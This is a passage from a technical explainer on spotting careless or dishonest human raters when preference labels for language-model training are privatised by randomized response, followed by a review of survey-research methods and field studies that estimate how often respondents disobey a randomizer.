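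A 5% false-alarm rate may also be too high. The test would flag about 50 of every 1,000 honest raters, and annotation firms sometimes ban the people they flag. Lowering the rate to 1% raises the number of questions needed at ε = 1 from 107 to 161.

A completely careless rater is fairly easy to detect. Detection is harder when a rater judges half of the comparisons and guesses the rest. Such a rater has an accuracy of 65%, and detecting them takes 72 questions without a randomizer and 423 at ε = 1. Raters may choose this level of effort deliberately. Liu and colleagues point out that if a bonus depends on passing, a rational rater works just hard enough to pass. In ordinary statistical theory, the probability of a wrong verdict falls exponentially with the number of questions n, but when raters adjust their effort to the test, the uncertainty in the verdict falls only in proportion to 1/√(n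 log n).

Someone who lies on every question is easier to detect than someone who guesses. At ε = 1, such a liar agrees with the known answers 36% of the time, and about 26 questions are enough to detect them. But few liars would have a reason to lie about everything. If a rater with 80% accuracy lies on a random tenth of comparisons, the collector needs about 410 known-answer questions to detect it without a randomizer and 2,600 at ε = 1. The test cannot detect a rater who lies only about one company's products unless some of the known-answer questions concern those products.

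### Two signs that a rater ignored the randomizer

Noncompliance leaves traces that lying doesn't. The easiest to see is a rater favoring whichever response comes first, even though the rating software shuffles the order. An honest rater's preferred response comes first half the time, so their reports should favor the first response about half the time, with or without flips. About one in a million honest raters would favor the first response in twenty reports in a row by chance.

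A careless rater might also click on the first response every time. At ε = 1, a working randomizer would then report the first response 73% of the time and would do so 20 times in a row only about once in 500 runs, so a perfect run of 20 suggests that the rater bypassed it. The collector can also detect a careless rater who uses the randomizer, since about 37 labels are enough to tell 73% from 50% at the error rates used above. This test works with any comparisons because the collector doesn't have to know which response is better.

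The other sign is agreeing with the right answers too often. The randomizer flips some labels even when a rater enters the right one every time, so nobody who uses it can agree with the right answers more than e^ε/(e^ε + 1) of the time on average. This limit is 88% at ε = 2, 73% at ε = 1 and 62% at ε = 0.5. A rater who skips the randomizer and reports a sincere opinion can exceed this limit.

Suppose a rater's agreement settles at 80% when the ceiling is 73%. Reports can be right 80% of the time only if the odds of keeping a label are at least 4 to 1, which means an ε of at least 1.39 instead of the promised 1. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) uses the same logic to check programs that release private versions of network data. If a test distinguishes two cases better than the promised ε allows, the result gives a minimum for the real privacy loss. In the rater's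 case, the loss would exceed the promised ε because the rater gave up their own protection.

The more accurate a rater who skips the die is, the sooner they can be detected. At ε = 1, a rater who gets 95% of the known-answer questions right stands out after about 22 of them. With 80% accuracy it takes about 325, because 80% is close to the 73% ceiling. Stronger privacy makes these raters easier to detect. At ε = 0.5, the rater with 80% accuracy stands out after about 55 questions, whereas at ε = 2 that rater stays below the ceiling and never stands out. Careless raters are harder to detect under stronger privacy because there is more noise.

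The ceiling also applies to opinions. Imagine a rater who favors one company's products in 30 comparisons out of 30. The collector may have no idea whether the products are good, but at ε = 1 even the most devoted customer would produce that record only once in 12,000 times. (The collector should decide in advance which patterns to look for. With thousands of raters and many possible patterns, some strange records will turn up by chance.)

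A cheat who knows about the ceiling can stay under it by reporting for the company only 73% of the time. Those reports look the same as those from an honest enthusiast, or from a liar who uses the randomizer, and they affect the average no more than theirs do. Occasional cheating is also hard to detect. At ε = 1, an honest rater with 80% accuracy who skips the randomizer one time in ten agrees with the right answers 65% of the time, compared with 64% for one who never skips it. The collector can only learn how common such skipping is by estimating a rate for the whole group.

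### Estimating each rater's errors without known answers

Known-answer questions take up raters' time and exist only where the answer is clear. The main alternative is to judge raters by how their labels compare with everyone else's. The standard model, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), goes back to work by Dawid and Skene in the late 1970s. It assumes that every item has a true label and gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each report for each true label. The large numbers are on the diagonal for an honest rater, where report and truth agree, and off it for a liar. A careless rater's two rows are the same. The other assumptions, according to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), are that a rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. Two raters who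 copy from the same chatbot violate the independence assumption.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, fit this model to preference labels, with "tie" as a third possible label. Their procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current confusion matrices, compute the probability of each possible true preference for every comparison.
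2. Given those probabilities, recompute each rater's confusion matrix as the share of times the rater gave each label, counting each comparison in proportion to how probable that true preference is.

Each round makes the observed labels more probable under the model, until the estimates converge to a local optimum. The average of a rater's diagonal entries is their reliability score. The method depends on most raters being better than chance. If most raters lied, the model would fit just as well with right and wrong swapped.

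Known flips fit into this model easily. If C is the rater's own confusion matrix and F is the randomizer's, with p on the diagonal and 1 − p elsewhere, the reports follow the product C·F. The collector knows F, so it can put the product into the first step and estimate C directly. It could also fit the ordinary model to the reports and correct afterwards. For a rater who is equally accurate on both labels, the correction is the known-answer formula solved for accuracy:

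a = 1/2 + c(ε)·(r − 1/2).

At ε = 1, correcting for randomized response changes a fitted accuracy of 64% to 80% and leaves 50% unchanged. It changes 80% to 115%. No rater can be 115% accurate, so this estimate points to noncompliance, just as agreement above the ceiling does.

Without known answers, the collector must compare a rater's labels with those of colleagues, which are also noisy. The smallest such test uses one honest colleague. Flips at ε = 1 cut the agreement between two honest raters with 80% accuracy from 68% to 54%, while a careless rater agrees with the colleague half the time with or without flips. The number of shared comparisons needed to tell an honest rater from a careless one therefore rises from 62 to about 1,440, compared with 107 when labels are flipped but the answers are known. If the collector instead uses the majority label of five honest colleagues, the test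 needs about 450 comparisons, each labelled by all five. Preference datasets with only one or a few labels per comparison can't support this test.

Flips would also distort the rest of Huang and colleagues' method, which gives a comparison more weight in training when reliable raters agree about it. At ε = 1, five raters who all prefer the same response produce five matching reports only 21% of the time. Unless the collector allows for the flips, most comparisons on which everybody agreed would look controversial and lose weight.

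In *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2018) study this kind of inference for other crowdsourced data. They estimate worker quality and the true answers together from randomized answers, protecting each answer separately. They warn that a little noise can grow as the procedure repeats, because errors in estimating quality cause errors in estimating the truth, and vice versa. Randomized response did poorly in their setting. Their bound on its average error is 3.55 points when answers range from 0 to 9, ε = 1 and workers answer a tenth of the tasks.

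Much of that error arises because Sun and colleagues also hide which tasks a worker skipped, so the randomizer turns most blanks into invented answers. Preference collectors don't have to hide this, since a company that assigns the comparisons already knows who labelled what. In Sun and colleagues' solution, the worker's device fits a short numerical profile to the worker's answers, adding noise during the fitting, and sends the answers that the profile predicts. In simulations with 2,000 workers, half of them of low quality, this added at most half a point of error even when workers skipped 90% of the tasks. The simulations measured the accuracy of the final answers but not whether the method could identify the bad workers.

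*Towards Differentially Private Truth Discovery for Crowd Sensing Systems* (2018) has each user draw a personal noise level at random before adding noise to the data. The collector gives noisier users less weight, so the combined result stays accurate even with a lot of noise. The varying noise levels make dishonest people harder to find, because a careful user who draws a high noise level gets the same low weight as a careless one. Flipping every rater's labels with the same known probability avoids this confusion. No published study appears to have tested whether a collector can use a model of this kind to identify dishonest preference raters whose labels pass through a randomizer.

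Even without a randomizer, a rater may get a low reliability score only because their taste is unusual. This is one reason *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual quality checks don't carry over to preference data. Huang and colleagues describe the "true preference" in their model as a statistical summary, not a single correct answer.

Removing raters with low scores can change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered the most inconsistent annotators out of human feedback data. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They attribute much of the inconsistency to people who had no settled opinion, made one up on the spot or understood the question differently. None of those people were lying, so a collector who screened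 them out as cheats would have changed the verdicts by removing honest raters.

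## Estimating how many people cheat without identifying them

A collector may be able to estimate how many people ignored the randomizer without knowing which ones did. Survey researchers have developed designs for this since the 1990s, mostly to study doping, benefit fraud and other behavior that people would rather deny. They usually define a cheater as someone who always says "no".

### Why one question is not enough

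Suppose respondents toss a coin, answer truthfully on heads and say "yes" on tails, and 55% of them say "yes". If everyone follows these instructions, 10% have engaged in the behavior, because all of them say "yes" and so does half of the other 90%. But the same 55% could come from a group in which 20% have engaged in the behavior and follow the instructions, 70% have not and follow the instructions, and 10% are cheaters who always say "no". It could also come from a group in which those shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. A bigger sample would measure the 55% more precisely, but it would not show which group produced it.

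The survey yields one proportion, and there are two unknowns. To estimate cheating, a design must yield at least as many independent proportions as it has unknowns, so researchers either collect more proportions or assume some of the unknowns away. For the main designs, the count is:

| Design | Proportions observed | Unknowns without cheating | Unknowns with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, one group | 1 | 1 | 2 |
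| One question, two groups with different odds | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One question, three groups, cheaters in both directions | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Two questions, any relation between the true answers | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Two questions, unrelated true answers | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| "Ever" and "last year" questions | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three questions, one group randomized and one asked directly | 14 | 7 | 9 |

### Two groups with different odds

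Clark and Desharnais obtain a second proportion by dividing respondents at random into two groups and giving each group a different chance of a forced "yes". Call these chances t₁ and t₂, and let y₁ and y₂ be the shares of each group that say "yes". The population has three types of people:

- honest "yes" people (share π), who have engaged in the behavior and say "yes" whether or not the answer is forced
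- honest "no" people (share β), who say "yes" only when forced
- cheaters (share γ), who never say "yes"

It follows that

y₁ = π + t₁β

y₂ = π + t₂β

Subtracting one equation from the other removes π, and the rest follows:

β = (y₁ − y₂) / (t₁ − t₂)

π = y₁ − t₁β

γ = 1 − π − β

This works because only cheaters would say "no" in a hypothetical third group where everyone is told to say "yes". The two real groups show how the share of "yes" answers rises with t, and extending that line to t = 1 gives the share in the hypothetical group. The cheating rate is 100% minus that share.

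Clark and Desharnais tried the method on 1,000 simulated people, of whom 3.7% were honest "yes", 86.4% honest "no" and 9.9% cheaters. A spinner forced a "yes" 75% of the time in one group of 500 and 25% of the time in the other. The groups gave 346 and 127 "yes" answers, so y₁ = 0.692 and y₂ = 0.254, and

β = (0.692 − 0.254) / 0.5 = 0.876

π = 0.692 − 0.75 × 0.876 = 0.035

γ = 1 − 0.035 − 0.876 = 0.089.

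The estimated cheating rate of 8.9% is close to the true 9.9%, but this is partly luck, because the estimate has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points and a 95% interval from 2.5% to 15.3%. The estimated share of honest "yes" people is 3.5%, with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the true share could easily be zero.

They also tested whether there was any cheating at all. If nobody cheated and nobody had engaged in the behavior, the spinner alone would produce about 375 and 125 "yes" answers, or 500 in total. The groups gave only 473. The best a no-cheating model can do with such a shortfall is to set π to zero, so 375 and 125 are its expected counts. Pearson's chi-square adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

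(346 − 375)²/375 + (154 − 125)²/125 + (127 − 125)²/125 + (373 − 375)²/375 = 9.01.

Without cheating, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time. Most of the total comes from the first group, where 154 people said "no" and the model predicts 125. That group's answers alone suggest cheating, since a count as low as 346 "yes" answers means that at least 7.7% of its members cheated, ignoring chance error. Estimating the actual percentage, rather than just the minimum, requires the second group.

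With 1,000 people and these odds, the test detects a cheating rate of 10% more than 90% of the time. Low rates are much harder to detect. Even with 100,000 people, the test would miss a rate of 1% about one time in ten. Clark and Desharnais don't think this matters much, because data with so little cheating are trustworthy anyway. They also show that when nobody cheats, splitting the sample gives a more precise estimate of π than using one group of the same total size.

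### Why the behavior itself has only a range

Cheaters may have nothing to hide, so anywhere from none to all of the estimated 8.9% in the simulated example might have engaged in the behavior. Clark and Desharnais therefore warn against using γ to correct π. They would report both numbers when γ is small compared with π and discard the data when γ is large, as in their own example.

Later researchers have been less strict. *Cheater Detection for Randomized Response-Techniques* (Feth, Frenger and colleagues, 2017) reports that these researchers usually publish a range from π, which assumes that no cheater has the trait, to π + γ, which assumes that all cheaters do. In the example, this range is 3.5% to 12.4%, before allowing for chance error.

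Even the upper end can be too low, because it assumes that people who say "yes" when the spinner forces it also answer truthfully when the spinner calls for the truth. Someone who follows the forced "yes" but otherwise denies the behavior says "yes" exactly as often as someone with nothing to admit, so the formulas count them as an honest "no". Feth and colleagues suggest that a design with more groups could estimate how many such people there are. But the two types are equally likely to say "yes" whatever the odds of a forced answer, so adding groups can't separate them.

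### When the groups cheat differently

The two-group design assumes that the cheating rate is the same in both groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they then receive different instructions. If only 25% of people are told to say "yes", a "yes" looks much more like an admission than if 75% are, so more people may refuse to say it.

Feth and colleagues simulated this problem with two groups of 500, using a variant of the design that also forces some "no" answers. In the less protected group, the randomizer forced a "yes" 10% of the time and 20% of people cheated. In the better-protected group, it forced a "yes" 70% of the time and 10% cheated. The average cheating rate was 15%, but the average estimate over 10,000 runs was only 6.7%. The extra cheaters lowered the share of "yes" answers in the less protected group, which widened the gap between the groups. In the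 formula, a wider gap means more honest "no" people, so their estimated share was 75% when the true share was 60%. The estimated range for the behavior was 18% to 25%, although 30% of the better-protected group were honest "yes" people. If the two groups' cheating rates had been swapped, the estimated cheating rate would have been about 23%.

The mistake would not show up in the data. Two proportions are just enough to estimate the unknowns, so the model fits perfectly whether or not its assumption holds.

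The choice of odds makes this problem hard to avoid. Chances of 10% and 90% would detect cheating with fewer people than 25% and 75%, but Clark and Desharnais expect that extreme odds would make people feel exposed and lead more of them to cheat. They recommend keeping both chances close to one half and using the largest possible sample. Feth and colleagues point out that the statistically ideal design would ask one group directly and force everyone in the other to say "yes", which would protect nobody.

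### People who always say "yes"

The other main assumption is that all cheaters say "no". The two-group formulas count anyone who always says "yes" as an honest respondent whose true answer is "yes". Feth and colleagues suggest that some people might always say "yes" to sabotage the survey, and others because "no" is the embarrassing answer, as it may be for teenagers asked whether they have tried drugs.

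Their solution is to use three groups, with these forced answers:

| Group | Forced "yes" | Forced "no" | Truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Group 1 has 60 points more forced "yes" than group 3, which changes the answers only of honest "no" people. Group 2 has 60 points more forced "no" than group 3, which changes the answers only of honest "yes" people. Neither change affects people who always give the same answer. Suppose the three groups say "yes" 70.5%, 19.5% and 37.5% of the time. The share of honest "no" people is (70.5 − 37.5)/0.6 = 55%, and that of honest "yes" people is (37.5 − 19.5)/0.6 = 30%. They account for 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 30 = 32.5 points of the "yes" answers in group 3. The remaining 5 points must come from people who always say "yes", which leaves 10% who always say "no".

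This design needs about 1,500 people to match the precision of the two-group version with 1,000. But the bias from using only two groups can be a worse problem. With groups 1 and 3 alone, if 10% of people always say "yes", the estimate of honest "yes" people is 11 points too high, while the estimated rate of "no" cheating is only about one point too low. As in the simpler design, the cheating rates have to be the same in all groups.

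Respondents who ignore the randomizer and answer at random behave, on average, like an even mix of always-"yes" and always-"no" cheaters. If 10% of respondents do this, each cheating rate estimated by the three-group design rises by five percentage points. In Clark and Desharnais's two-group design, the estimated cheating rate and the estimated share of honest "yes" people each rise by five points.

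### Several questions for each person

Another approach is to keep everyone in one group and ask each person several randomized questions. Someone who follows the randomizer will usually have to say "yes" at some point, so an excess of people who say "no" to everything suggests cheating. Researchers call this kind of cheating "self-protective no-saying".

With two questions, the survey gives the shares of people who report yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no. These add up to 100%, so only three are independent. The true answers have just as many unknowns, which leaves nothing with which to estimate a cheating rate. Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden (2024), in *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response*, explain that the model becomes solvable if the two behaviors are assumed to be unrelated and cheating is equally common whatever a person's true answers. If θ is the share of people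 who always say "no", the solution can then be written as

1 − θ = (share saying "yes" to the first question) × (share saying "yes" to the second) / (share saying "yes" to both).

If the answers to two questions are unrelated, then among people who follow the randomizer, the share saying "yes" to both equals the product of the shares saying "yes" to each. Adding people who always say "no" lowers the product more than it lowers the share of double "yes" answers. The product divided by that share equals 1 − θ, where θ is the proportion of people who always say "no". In one of the paper's examples, 50% of people have the first trait, 20% have the second, the randomizer keeps 80% of answers and flips the rest, and 20% of people always say "no". The survey would then find 40% saying "yes" to the first question, 25.6% to the second and 12.8% to both. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.256 / 0.128 = 0.8,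 so θ is 20%, which matches the share assumed in the example.

The estimate is sensitive to the assumption that the two traits are unrelated. In a second example, 30% have the first trait and 40% the second, but only 10% have both, slightly fewer than the 12% expected if the traits were unrelated. The estimated cheating rate falls from 20% to 16.4%. In practice, people who break one rule are probably more likely to break another, which would make the estimate too high instead. If 20% had both traits, the estimate would be 32%. With that overlap, it would be 15% even if nobody cheated, because a surplus of innocent people affects the formula in the same way as a surplus of cheaters.

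A third question allows a weaker assumption, under which any two behaviors may be related. The survey then yields seven independent proportions, but the true answers already have seven unknowns, so researchers must remove one to estimate the cheating rate as well. They do this by assuming that the relation between any two behaviors is equally strong whether or not a person has engaged in the third. Cruyff, Böckenholt and colleagues (2008), in *Accounting for self-protective responses in randomized response data*, use a different restriction for a 2004 survey of 870 Dutch benefit recipients. They assume that the number of rules a person has broken follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events. After accounting for noise from the randomizer, they use the distribution to predict how many people should give no incriminating answers, and they attribute any excess to self-protection.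 The estimate therefore depends on the Poisson assumption, since a large group of people who never break any rules could also produce an excess.

All of these models assume that cheaters say "no" to every question. *The multidimensional randomized response design* (Cruyff, Böckenholt and van der Heijden, 2016) contrasts this with evasion that depends on the question, where people follow the randomizer until a question becomes too sensitive. The two-question formula can completely miss this second kind of evasion. If some people evade only the second question, independently of everything else, the share saying "yes" to that question and the share saying "yes" to both fall by the same factor. The ratio of the two shares stays the same, and the behavior looks rarer than it is.

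### Asking some people directly

van den Hout, Böckenholt and van der Heijden (2010), in *Estimating the prevalence of sensitive behaviour and cheating with a dual design*, combine several questions with two groups, and ask one of the groups directly. This lets them estimate a separate cheating rate for each group instead of assuming that the two are equal.

Their data come from a 2002 survey in which the Dutch Department of Social Affairs questioned people who had received disability benefit for at least a year. The department asked whether they had done small jobs for friends or acquaintances without reporting the income, held an unreported job or worked for an employment agency, or worked off the books. It put these questions to 1,760 people through a randomizer and to 467 directly. The second group could be smaller because direct answers contain no added noise.

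Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, which give seven independent proportions in each of the two groups. These 14 proportions have to determine nine unknowns, of which seven describe true behavior and two are cheating rates. Cheaters in either group always say "no" three times, so they make the other seven sets of answers rarer without changing their relative frequencies.

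| | Randomized | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,760 | 467 |
| Said "no" to all three questions | 908 (52%) | 420 (90%) |
| Estimated cheating rate | 15.7% | 53.6% |
| 95% interval | 9.7% to 21.8% | 33.0% to 69.4% |

The intervals don't overlap, so the randomizer seems to have made people considerably more cooperative. The result holds when the model uses only two of the three questions, with estimates of 19% to 20% for the randomized group and 58% to 64% for the direct group.

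A "cheater" in this model is someone who would say "no" three times regardless of the truth, and many cheaters had nothing to report. The estimate that more than half of the people asked directly were cheaters therefore does not mean that more than half lied. The model estimates that 77.6% of all recipients had followed all three rules. If cheaters broke the rules as often as everyone else, as the model assumes, about 22% of them had something to hide. These cheaters make up 12% of the people asked directly, in addition to the 10% who admitted to at least one violation.

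With randomized response, there is a similar gap between the share of people who cheat and the share of answers that are wrong. Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden give the example of a population where 20% always say "no", 10% have the sensitive trait, and the randomizer keeps five answers out of six. Only 4.7% of all answers are wrong, because most of the cheaters would have had to say "no" anyway.

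The assumption that cheaters resemble everyone else is doubtful for the Dutch survey. In both groups, recipients who denied that breaking the rules could be advantageous were more likely to cheat. Van den Hout and colleagues suspect that these people also answered the attitude question dishonestly. If they were more likely than other recipients to have broken the rules, the true share of recipients who followed the rules was below 77.6%.

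The design also needs the two groups to have the same mix of true behavior, and it doesn't count someone who admits to one violation but hides another. It works poorly with a single question. Van den Hout and colleagues tried to fix this by splitting each group into men and women and assuming that both sexes cheat equally often. This gave them four proportions for four unknowns, the minimum needed for an estimate, but the data still couldn't determine the answer.

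### "Ever" and "last year"

For some pairs of questions, logic alone rules out one combination of truthful answers. If a survey asks whether people have ever used steroids and whether they have used them in the last year, nobody can truthfully answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. In *The analysis of randomized response "ever" and "last year" questions* (2023), Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden use this restriction to reduce the number of unknowns by one, and their 2024 paper uses that reduction to estimate cheating.

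Randomization does produce no–yes reports, but the collector can correct for it. Let NN, NY, YN and YY be the shares of the four reports, with the answer to "ever" first, and let p be the probability that the randomizer keeps an answer. The corrected share of people who are truly no–yes is

v = [p²·NY − p(1 − p)(NN + YY) + (1 − p)²·YN] / (2p − 1)².

If everyone follows the randomizer, v should be close to zero. People who always report no–no push it below zero, because the correction expects their answers to include some flips. The cheating rate is therefore

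θ = −v·(2p − 1)² / [p(1 − p)].

The 2024 paper applies the model to two Dutch doping surveys. The first, by HAN University of Applied Sciences and Utrecht University, covered 2,269 male gym users. They saw the words "yes" and "no" switching rapidly between a circle and a square, clicked to stop them, and reported which shape contained their true answer. The software fixed the odds so that p = 5/6. Asked about steroids, 1,468 men reported no–no, 287 no–yes, 368 yes–no and 146 yes–yes. This gives v = −1.45% and a cheating rate of 4.6%. The standard error is 4.1 points, so the cheating rate could be zero.

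Adding a randomized question about SARMs, a newer type of muscle-building drug, raised the estimate to 6.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The authors consider this significant because the model that includes cheating scores better on the Akaike criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. But the improvement is less than one point, and an ordinary 95% interval would still include zero.

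The Doping Authority Netherlands ran the second survey in 2014, with 1,050 elite athletes. It asked whether they had ever used anabolic drugs and whether they had in the last year, then asked the same two questions about blood manipulation. Digital dice randomized the answers, again with p = 5/6. About half of the athletes had to give a forced "yes" or "no" on some rolls. The others answered "A" or "B", and the dice determined which letter meant "yes". The estimated cheating rate was 7.1%, with a standard error of 3.7, so the evidence for some cheating is a little stronger than in the first survey. An estimated 5% of the athletes had ever used either kind of doping if none of the cheaters had, and 12% if all of them had.

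The estimates assume that cheaters say "no" to both questions about a drug. But someone who used steroids last year might admit to having ever used them and deny only the recent use. When Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden allowed for this among the gym users, the model estimated that 42% of last-year users answered this way instead of saying "yes" twice. The estimated share of last-year steroid users rose from 5% to 13%, and the general cheating rate from 6.4% to 9.9%. The athletes' data showed no sign of this behavior. The two models fit the gym data about equally well, with the Akaike criterion slightly favoring the simpler one, but they give very different estimates of steroid use.

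These designs need large samples. If 90% of people have never engaged in the behavior, an 80% chance of detecting a 5% cheating rate requires around 10,000 people with one pair of questions and 4,000 with two pairs. For a 10% cheating rate, the required samples are about 2,500 and 800. Making the randomizer noisier by lowering p from 5/6 to 2/3 makes cheating easier to detect, because honest people then have to say "yes" more often and are easier to distinguish from people who never say it. However, it also makes the estimate of the behavior itself less precise.

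### Easier instructions

A forced "yes" can feel like a false confession. The unrelated-question model avoids this by asking each person either the sensitive question or a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in a certain month. *Cheater Detection Using the Unrelated Question Model* (Reiber, Pope and Ulrich, 2023) extends this model to estimate cheating, and provides formulas as well as tests of whether the extended versions fit the data.

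The two-group logic carries over. Let r₁ and r₂ be the chances of getting the sensitive question in each group, and b the known chance that the true answer to the harmless question is "yes". Honest "yes" people say "yes" to the sensitive question, everyone except the cheaters answers the harmless one truthfully, and cheaters always say "no". The share of "yes" answers in the first group is then

y₁ = r₁π + (1 − r₁)·b·(1 − γ),

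and likewise for the second. Solving the two equations gives

1 − γ = (r₁y₂ − r₂y₁) / [b(r₁ − r₂)].

For example, if r₁ = 75%, r₂ = 25% and b = 50%, and the groups say "yes" 26.25% and 38.75% of the time, the cheating rate is 10%.

As before, the cheating rate has to be the same in both groups. The design also requires an accurate value for b. If the true value in this example were 48% instead of 50%, the estimated cheating rate would be 13.6%, and more than a quarter of that would be due to the wrong birth statistics. A person who answers the birthday question truthfully but denies the sensitive behavior counts as an honest "no". *Self-protecting responses in randomized response designs*, by Reiber, Bryce and Ulrich, used the extended model in a preregistered online survey on partner violence during the COVID-19 pandemic, asking about both victims and perpetrators.

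Birthdays can also replace the spinner in the original two-group design. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* surveyed recreational triathletes, who were asked to think of their mother's or best friend's birthday. Some were told to answer the doping question truthfully if the birthday fell between January and March and to say "yes" otherwise. Others were told to answer truthfully if it fell between April and December and to say "yes" otherwise. Each athlete answered one question about physical doping and one about cognitive doping, with weaker protection on one and stronger protection on the other. No group therefore had the weaker protection on both questions, but people could still cheat more on the question that protected them less.

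*A New Approach to Detecting Cheating in Sensitive Surveys* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2024) presents the Cheating Detection Triangular Model, which simplifies the instructions further by removing the rule about when to tell the truth. Respondents read a sensitive and a harmless question together and report only whether the answer to at least one of them is "yes". Someone with the sensitive trait should always report this, and someone without it should do so only if the harmless answer is "yes". These are the same probabilities as with a forced "yes", so the formulas of Clark and Desharnais apply, with t₁ and t₂ as the chances of a "yes" to the harmless question in two groups. The model also makes the same assumptions, that cheating is equally common in both groups and that cheaters always choose "no to both". It did best when Meisters and colleagues compared three designs using people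 whose true status they knew.

### Designs without an obvious safe answer

All of these methods require knowing which answer a cheater will give. The extended crosswise model is designed to prevent cheating by removing the safe answer. Respondents again see a sensitive and a harmless statement, but they report either "exactly one is true" or "both or neither are true." They are split into two groups whose harmless statements have different probabilities of being true, for example 10% in the first group and 90% in the second. Someone with the sensitive trait will usually report "exactly one" in the first group and "both or neither" in the second. If everyone follows the instructions, "exactly one" should be as common in the first group as "both or neither" is in the second, so a difference suggests biased answers.

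*Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* proves that the extended crosswise model can't estimate cheating by people who work out which answer is safer. They avoid "exactly one" in the first group and "both or neither" in the second, so both shares fall by the same amount and remain equal. The test detects cheating only when the shares differ, so it also misses random answering, which moves both shares toward 50%.

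*The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods of correcting for random answers and applies both to doping estimates from four surveys of elite athletes. The first estimates the share of random answers by including a pair of harmless statements to which the researchers already know both answers. If attentive people always get this pair right and random answerers get it wrong half the time, the share of random answerers is twice the error rate. Each attentive person who misreads the statements would therefore add two to the estimated number of random answerers. The second method gives less weight to people who finish the survey implausibly fast. Neither method detects careful cheaters, who have no reason to rush or to get a harmless statement wrong.

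## How often people disobey the randomizer, and why

The cheating rates in the previous section depend on assumptions about what cheaters do, and estimates from such designs have ranged from about 5% to 50% of respondents. A few researchers have avoided those assumptions by rigging the randomizer so that they knew which answer it required, or by questioning people whose true answers they already had. They found plenty of disobedience, which can raise an estimate as well as lower it, so some apparent successes of randomized response may reflect confusion rather than honesty.

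### Refusing a required answer

In *Validity of Forced Responses in a Randomized Response Model* (1982), Edgell, Himmelfarb and Duchan tested obedience directly with a forced-response design, which requires some people to say "yes" or "no" whatever the truth. They fixed the randomizer's outcomes in advance. On a question about homosexual experiences, about 25% of the people who had to say "yes" said "no". This measures noncompliance cleanly, because the required answer had nothing to do with the truth. But the figure comes from one very sensitive question, and Edgell and colleagues linked refusal to required answers that were socially undesirable.

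The same researchers repeated the test ten years later with the unrelated-question design. Depending on the sensitive question, between 2% and 10% of respondents answered the harmless question falsely when the true answer could have been mistaken for an admission. People seem more willing to say an embarrassing "yes" when it truthfully answers a question.

"No" can also be the embarrassing answer, as when Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) asked Americans whether they had voted, in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*. In one online survey, 2,012 people flipped a coin, answered truthfully on heads and had to select "no" on tails. Even if everyone had voted, only about half should have said "yes". Slightly more than half did, so the estimated turnout was an impossible 102%, compared with 59.5% among people who were asked directly. In a telephone survey that used unrelated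 questions, the estimate was 112%, compared with 72% for the direct question.

Holbrook and Krosnick suspect that the technique inflates reports of every behavior, good or bad, but their results by education suggest a more specific error, in which voters said "yes" when the coin required a "no". Among college graduates, the coin survey put turnout at 130% and the direct question put it at 79%. Among people who hadn't finished high school, the figures were 72% and 44%. The impossible figure came from the graduates, which counts against the idea that people simply found the task too hard. But in both groups the coin figure is about 1.64 times the direct one. That is the ratio to expect if nearly two thirds of the voters told to say "no" disobeyed, whether they ignored the coin or balked at denying that they had voted.

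Refusals on this scale can push an estimate below zero. *Privacy and Survey Research* (Groenewoud, 2015) describes an online survey that asked 7,293 Dutch companies about the illegal employment of foreign workers and used virtual dice as the randomizer. The first estimate of lawbreaking was −2.9%, because the companies gave fewer incriminating answers than the dice alone should have produced. On the four most sensitive questions, 61.5% of companies gave the innocent answer every time, although only 43.5% should have done so even if no company had broken the law. To explain that gap, at least 32% of companies would have to have given the innocent answer whatever the dice showed. Groenewoud puts the figure at 40%, on the more realistic assumption that some companies had broken the law.

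He also checked the result against 436 participating companies that labor inspectors had visited a year earlier. The inspectors had found violations at 17.4% of them, and the survey gave 17.8% after he corrected for suspected cheaters. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because with so few companies, the noise from the dice gives the estimate a standard error of three to four percentage points.

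### People with a known record

Another way to check the method is to question people who are all known to be guilty. *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning* (van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues, 1998) reports interviews from 1995 with people whom Dutch social security offices had caught hiding income. The interviewers didn't know that anyone in the sample had been caught, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers would find out. Everyone's true answer was "yes", so a perfect method would have given an estimate of 100%.

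One group of 96 people threw two dice. They had to answer "yes" if the total was 2 to 4, "no" if it was 11 or 12, and truthfully otherwise. An estimated 43% of them had hidden income. Another 105 people drew a card from each of two stacks, one with 80% red cards and the other with 20%. They named the color of the first card if their true answer was "yes" and of the second if it was "no". This procedure is mathematically equivalent to flipping a preference label at ε = 1.4, and it gave an estimate of 49%. Of 99 people who were asked directly, 25% admitted hiding income, as did 19% of 47 who typed their answers into a computer.

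Randomization thus seems to have nearly doubled the rate of admission while still missing at least half of the fraud. Even though we know the truth, we can't tell how people hid the rest. With the dice, 92% of people should have said "yes" and about 49% did. That could happen if 47% of them ignored the dice and always said "no", or if everyone obeyed the forced answers but 57% lied whenever the dice called for the truth.

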